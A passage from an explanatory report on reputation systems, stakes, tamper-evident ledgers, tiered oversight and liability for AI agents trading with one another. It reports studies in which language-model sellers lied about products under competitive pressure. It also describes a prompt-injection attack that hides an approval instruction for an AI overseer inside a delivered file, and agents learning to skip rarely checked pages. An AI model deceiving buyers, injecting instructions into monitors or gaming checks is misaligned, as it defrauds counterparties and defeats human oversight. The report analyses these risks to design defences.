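Even so, the experiment is weak evidence of how well ratings restrain a seller, because bad ratings did not reduce these sellers' sales. The buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer. GPT-4o cheated less than a seller that cared only about profit, which would have lied every time.

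Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, ran a market in which low ratings reduced sales. Even when told to be honest, language-model sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63–80% of listings, depending on the model. They did so much less after a short note, sent only once their rating had fallen, prompted them to reconsider their behavior. Stating the rating rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. A penalty that makes lying unprofitable may therefore still fail to deter a seller that doesn't connect its lost sales with its lies.

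### Remedies and their costs

An agent caught cheating loses its stake immediately, even if it will never need its reputation again. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller caught lying forfeited the $8. Stakes reduced deceptive sales from about 46 to 14 per run. But they barely helped when the researchers told sellers that competitors were slashing prices. In that case, there were 8 deceptive sales with stakes and 10 without.

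Those buyers learned the true quality as soon as they had paid, but the coffee-machine company can't read Japanese, so it would have to pay an expert before it could challenge anything. A stake is also an expense for honest sellers. In the $100 example, a $44 stake costs the seller 88 cents per period, nearly a fifth of its $5 fee. Gatta and colleagues note that stakes could encourage cheating if they cost more to maintain than honest work earns.

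A marketplace that can't verify quality could still act on complaints. Yang and colleagues propose ignoring complaints up to the rate that honest sellers receive by mistake, and penalising only the excess. The penalty rises with the seller's rating because they assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less and complain less often. With the paper's settings, the marketplace ignores a complaint rate of about 7.5%, and the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for a bottom-rated one. The scheme doesn't help if buyers, like the coffee-machine company, don't notice that anything is wrong.

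Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only reviews that refer to a verified payment or task. Someone has to check the payment, because on Base they flagged reviews with a self-declared proof of payment as often as reviews without one. Even then, a seller could still pay itself through an invented customer and lose only the transaction fees. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to money sent to the same shared escrow contract, so the payment alone does not show which agent did the job.

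Replacing averages with medians would stop a single extreme score from ruining an agent's rating. But a cheater that posts more reviews than the honest customers controls the median. Against four honest reviews it needs five fake ones, which would cost less than two cents on Base. Medians also hide rare but serious failures, since a seller that robs one customer in ten and satisfies the rest has a perfect median.

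AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues propose, limits how much money fake identities can attract. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, in dollars, to other agents. A payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller. Suppose honest agents have extended $10 to each of two accounts that a cheat controls. The cheat can create 10,000 more accounts that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer must pass through one of those two links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk. A complaint from the buyer permanently removes the capacity behind the payment. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment.

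In tests of a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment costs about $0.04–$0.21, which is affordable for a $100 job. Newcomers face higher costs. The system starts from a few agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new seller gets its first trust by paying one of them a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust it receives. A translator without contacts would have to pay $100 to qualify for a $100 job, or start with $5 jobs and work up, which is a form of the dues Friedman and Resnick describe. A patient cheat could also complete 20 honest $100 jobs, build up $2,000 of trust and then steal that amount. The limit covers only payments, so it does not prevent a leak of the manual.

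Proof of personhood would directly limit how many names a person can get. Friedman and Resnick suggested something similar in 2001, when they proposed giving each person one free pseudonym per marketplace that could not be replaced. A banned seller could not return, and inventing 50 customers would require 50 people. But people can lend or sell their identities, like the straw men in China's agent identity system. Companies that run hundreds of agents would need rules for sharing one identity, and a person whose agent was hacked could not easily start over.

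The buyer can also reduce the temptation on its own by trusting the seller with less at a time. By the formula, the seller would gain only 25 cents from cheating on a $5 sample, even with no stake. The coffee-machine company could send one page of an old, already public manual and pay someone to check the translation. A seller planning to cheat on the larger job would translate that page perfectly, so the sample is better evidence of the seller's Japanese than of its honesty.

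## Ledgers and oversight: recording what happened and acting on it

Suppose the sample page is perfect, the company sends the manual, and on Friday the seller's agent delivers a long file of gibberish. The seller insists that the translation was good, that the deadline was Monday, and that its agent has deleted the manual. The signed terms settle the deadline. To judge the other two claims, an arbitrator needs a record of what happened after the signing that neither side could have secretly changed.

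### How a record becomes tamper-evident

The simplest method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Suppose entry 1 records that the buyer sent the manual, entry 2 contains the hash of the file that the seller delivered, and entry 3 records the payment. If the seller later changes entry 2 to contain the hash of a better translation, entry 2 will no longer match the hash stored in entry 3. The seller could update entry 3, but then it would no longer match the hash stored in entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

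A hash chain alone does not stop the log's operator from rewriting entries, because the operator can recompute millions of hashes in seconds. Others can detect the change only if someone besides the operator has kept a hash from after the altered entry. If the company's agent saved the log's latest hash on Friday evening, the operator has no practical way to rewrite Friday's entries and still produce that hash.

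Checking an early entry in a chain means recomputing every later one. Checking is much faster with a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. With eight entries, anyone who holds entry 3 and the root needs only three more hashes to confirm that the entry is in the log: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and 20 SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes.

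The operator could still show the buyer one root and the seller another. Users can catch this by comparing roots. They can also ask for a consistency proof, a similar set of hashes that shows today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged.

### Who runs the log

Websites already depend on public logs of this kind. Browsers trust a website's encryption certificate because a certification authority has issued it, but an authority can make mistakes or misbehave. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies public logs of these certificates, so that anyone can spot a suspect one and audit the logs. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs, which would effectively force the authorities to log them all. Such logs now cover billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies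 the same technique to the actions of AI agents.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) would do something similar for agents' identities. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties each agent to an internet domain name. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues certificates and enters each registration, renewal and revocation in a public log. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new entry. The log would therefore show which version the seller had declared when the company sent the manual, but not what that version did with it. The specification was a draft due to expire in October, and the ANS home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the project's specifications as drafts.

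A blockchain spreads the record over many computers, which follow a common procedure to agree on the next block of entries.

| | One operator's log | Public transparency log (ANS) | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The operator | Registration authorities with an approved key | Anyone who pays the fee |
| Whom the buyer must trust | The operator, unless outsiders keep its old hashes | The registration authority and log operator not to collude | The network as a whole, and the code of any contract it uses |
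| Cost | Very little per entry | Operators pay for the servers | A fee per entry, typically 0.3 to 5.5 cents for an ERC-8004 review |
| Privacy | The operator decides who can read it | Anyone can read the registrations | Anyone can read the entries, usually forever |

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company may act as both registration authority and log operator, and could then forge entries without any independent check. Their main remedy is to periodically publish the log's root hash on a separate distributed ledger. The company then can't backdate an entry, although it can still log a false one with the current date. One root can cover a million entries, so publishing it costs little. A marketplace could do the same with its own log of deals instead of putting each $100 job on a blockchain.

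### The case for blockchains

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents need blockchains because banks and courts serve only people and companies. Anyone who generates a pair of keys can hold and send money on a blockchain without an identity document. A smart contract can keep a payment in escrow and release it when the seller's agent proves it has done the work. Blockchains can also handle tiny payments. A card processor that charges 30 cents plus a percentage is impractical for an agent paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model.

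The argument about tiny payments is persuasive, but it hardly matters for a $100 job. Open participation has a drawback as well as benefits for the coffee-machine company, because the company cannot easily sue a seller that needs no identity document. The seller's agent doesn't need its own bank account, because its principal can have one.

Escrow would help the company most, but it requires a way to check that the seller did the work. In Xu's example the job is a computation, which software can verify. Facts outside the blockchain are harder to verify because someone has to report them to the contract. Xu considers this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, unsolved for deals between agents. A smart contract can't evaluate Japanese text, so a translator or an AI judge would have to do it. The company would then be trusting that judge much as it would trust an ordinary escrow service.

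### What a ledger leaves out

A ledger can show that someone made an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true. The seller's agent can log "manual deleted, 14:02" and still keep a copy. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect too much when they want ledgers to provide "a tamper-proof record of all agent actions".

A ledger also cannot show that the record is complete. If the agent sends the manual to a competitor through another channel, the log has no entry for it. Certificate logs deal with omissions by making unlogged certificates worthless, and a marketplace could similarly withhold payment for unlogged deliveries. That would not help against a leak, because the competitor has no reason to demand a log entry.

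Permanence also conflicts with privacy law. European law gives people the right to have their personal data corrected and, in many cases, erased, but blockchains have no standard way to delete an entry. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its final guidance on this in July. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) strongly discourages storing personal data on a blockchain as plain text. Even an account identifier can be personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person.

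One workaround is to keep the documents in an ordinary database and put only their hashes on the blockchain. A plain hash of something short, such as a name, offers little protection, because anyone can hash a long list of names and look for a match. The EDPB therefore describes methods that mix a secret key into the hash. If the marketplace later deletes both the document and the key, the remaining entry reveals very little. It also becomes useless as evidence, so the marketplace would need to keep the documents until the time for disputes has passed.

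Under the guidelines, organisations should also favour permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, unless they have well-documented reasons not to. This removes the open participation Xu values. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final text for giving no concrete example of a lawful use of a public, permissionless blockchain.

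### A dispute in three tiers

A record has no effect unless someone acts on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. The $100 dispute might pass through them as follows.

1. **AI overseers** watch the market in real time, enforce simple rules and flag anomalies. One of them notices that the seller has delivered the same file to 12 customers.
2. **Automated adjudication systems** place a temporary hold on the $100 and collect the evidence: the signed terms, the log entries and the delivered file.
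3. **Human experts** examine the case. One who reads Japanese would recognise the gibberish in a minute.

The third step would probably never happen, because only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases go to humans, and a bad $100 translation is none of these. The second tier presumably decides the dispute, as the word "adjudication" suggests, but the paper says only that it places holds and gathers data. The paper's recommendations describe a slightly different system, in which automated protocols freeze a suspicious deal and human reviewers are the second tier. That version leaves unclear who would decide an ordinary dispute.

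An agent economy would produce a very large number of ordinary disputes. In a market with a million deals a day, a fraud rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 fraudulent deals. If overseers caught 99% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest deals, they would raise 990 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of the flags would be right.

Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 229 people working eight-hour days. Holding every flagged deal, at $100 each, would freeze almost $1 million of honest sellers' money each day. The second tier's main task is therefore to release honest deals quickly. If it confirms 95% of the frauds and clears 95% of the honest deals, about 1,440 cases a day remain, 65% of them fraudulent, and thirty reviewers could handle them.

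This calculation assumes that the two tiers make independent mistakes. The second may well flag the same honest deals as the first, especially if both run on the same model. Reducing false alarms at the start would help more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, half of the flags would be correct, whereas detecting every fraud would add only ten correct flags a day.

### Who checks the overseers?

An overseer that reads documents is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI system processes. The seller could hide a sentence in the Japanese file telling the overseer to approve the delivery. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that such attacks were becoming less successful. But skilled attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models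 released up to July 2025. The update describes monitoring as useful but substantially limited, so developers combine several safeguards.

Chan and colleagues warn that human reviewers may ignore flags that come too often, and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. A reviewer who finds that ten out of eleven flags are false will soon start dismissing flags without reading them.

Random audits would not reveal much about missed frauds. In the example, ten frauds remain among 989,020 unflagged deals, so an auditor would have to examine about 99,000 deals, on average, to find one. Planting known frauds and counting how many the overseers catch would be far more efficient. Someone other than the marketplace should run these tests, because a marketplace that earns a fee on every deal has a reason to prefer lenient overseers.

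The tiers also require an operator with the power to freeze payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems governed by one organisation, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Hybrid oversight suits a marketplace with common rules, but if the two agents found each other on the open internet, there might be no operator to freeze the payment.

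### Reports and refunds

When monitoring misses an incident, the victim may be the first to notice it. Chan and colleagues propose systems that let agents, as well as people, report incidents. Such reports would be particularly valuable for agents that people run on their own computers, because counterparties can report what these agents did even though no hosting company can monitor them. If 12 buyers report the same gibberish, an investigator can see a pattern that no single buyer could.

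An incident reporting system would need to filter reports, because agents can write convincing false ones in bulk. A dishonest translator could use false reports to have a rival's payments frozen. Requiring reporters to link their reports to a legal identity would help. Somebody also has to act on the reports, but according to Chan and colleagues, no reporting system for AI incidents committed a government or industry to respond as of 2025.

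The two sides might agree in advance to a rollback, which lets a neutral monitor reverse the payment if it finds that one agent manipulated the other. This is much easier while the money is in escrow. A completed blockchain payment usually can't be removed, so the seller would have to make a new payment to refund the money.

Easy refunds also create moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else bears the cost. If the company knew it could always reverse a payment, it might stop checking its agent's purchases. Chan and colleagues suggest charging premiums or deductibles, as insurers do.

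### Who is liable?

The laws that Tomašev and colleagues envisage would let regulators impose sanctions and revoke credentials, and might also make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Every buyer would then have to help enforce registration, since the coffee-machine company would break the law by hiring an unregistered translator. Revocation would also be much more serious, because an agent that lost its registration would lose all its law-abiding customers.

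Compensation depends on what went wrong. The DeepMind paper lists seven sources of failure and notes that different parties may be liable for each. The examples and potentially liable parties below are illustrations.

| Source of failure | In the translation job | First suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | It invents a safety warning | The model's developer |
| The software around the model | It attaches another customer's file | The agent's developer |
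| Faulty data in the request | The buyer sends an outdated manual | The buyer |
| A malicious user | The seller tells its agent to sell the manual | The seller |
| Hacking by another agent | A competitor's agent tricks the seller's agent into forwarding the manual | The competitor |
| Misalignment that arises from interactions | Translation agents pick up from one another a habit of skipping pages that buyers rarely check | Nobody obvious |
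| Faulty safeguards | An overseer approves the gibberish | The overseer's operator |

For harm that emerges from many agents acting together, Tomašev and colleagues propose treating the whole group as one accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation. This avoids a hopeless search for the one agent that started it. But a group of translation agents that gradually developed the same harmful behavior would lack a corporation's registered address, assets and known members, so a court could hold the group responsible and still have nobody to collect compensation from. The proposal would need a further rule, such as requiring agents in a marketplace to contribute to a common compensation fund.

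The alternative is to trace each act to a legal person through identity binding. Chan and colleagues note that this could provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal. This is clearly the better approach for the $100 job, because it gives the company a named defendant who may be able to pay. It works less well when a thousand principals each contributed a little to the damage.

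Xu considers three ways to pay for harm. The agent's human sponsor can bear full liability, an insurer can pay and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, or the agent can forfeit a stake. Xu recommends starting with sponsors and gradually moving towards insurance and stakes. Insurance seems especially suitable for small jobs, because a company would not sue over $100, but an insurer facing hundreds of claims against the same seller might.

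### Agents that nobody issued

Registration and revocation depend on somebody who can issue an agent's identity and take it away, such as the company that hosts the agent, a marketplace or a state. However, a freelance translator can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are freely available, and run an agent at home, where the model's developer can't see or control it. The translator can create a DID for the agent and even sign a credential stating which model it runs, but the buyer has no reason to believe the credential.

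ANS offers a partial solution. An applicant needs little more than a domain name, a version number and a working address for the agent, so the translator could register from home. However, the basic check confirms that the applicant controls the domain but not who the applicant is, so a cheat with a bad record could buy another domain. A verified company identifier is optional.

In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. He called for what amounts to a digital birth certificate for agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

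### What governments actually require

By late 2026, governments had imposed few duties that directly affect deals between agents. The clearest new one came from the EU, which since 2 August has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The EU postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

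Courtney and colleagues are generous in seeing the disclosure rule as a step towards mandatory, verifiable identities for agents. The seller's agent could comply by telling a human customer "I am an AI", without naming its principal or showing an ID. The rule also protects people, but the coffee-machine company's buyer is an agent. Privacy law probably affects agent markets more in practice for now, because it already limits what they may write to a permanent ledger.

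Estonia has proposed something closer to a register of agents. Its draft would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, so that authorities could check whom an agent acts for. The government originally wanted to include companies and allow several agents per person, but it has narrowed the first stage to one agent per individual, which would exclude the coffee-machine company. Experts have warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

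Elsewhere, NIST was still developing guidance, and China's national identity system for agents was in internal testing when its developers described it. None of these measures requires a seller's agent to identify itself to a buyer's agent, or forbids the buyer from dealing with one that doesn't.

National registers could also make cross-border business harder. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the EU, the United States and China as developing "fundamentally incompatible" frameworks for governing AI. If each eventually required registration on its own terms, a translator might have to register the same agent three times to serve customers in all three.
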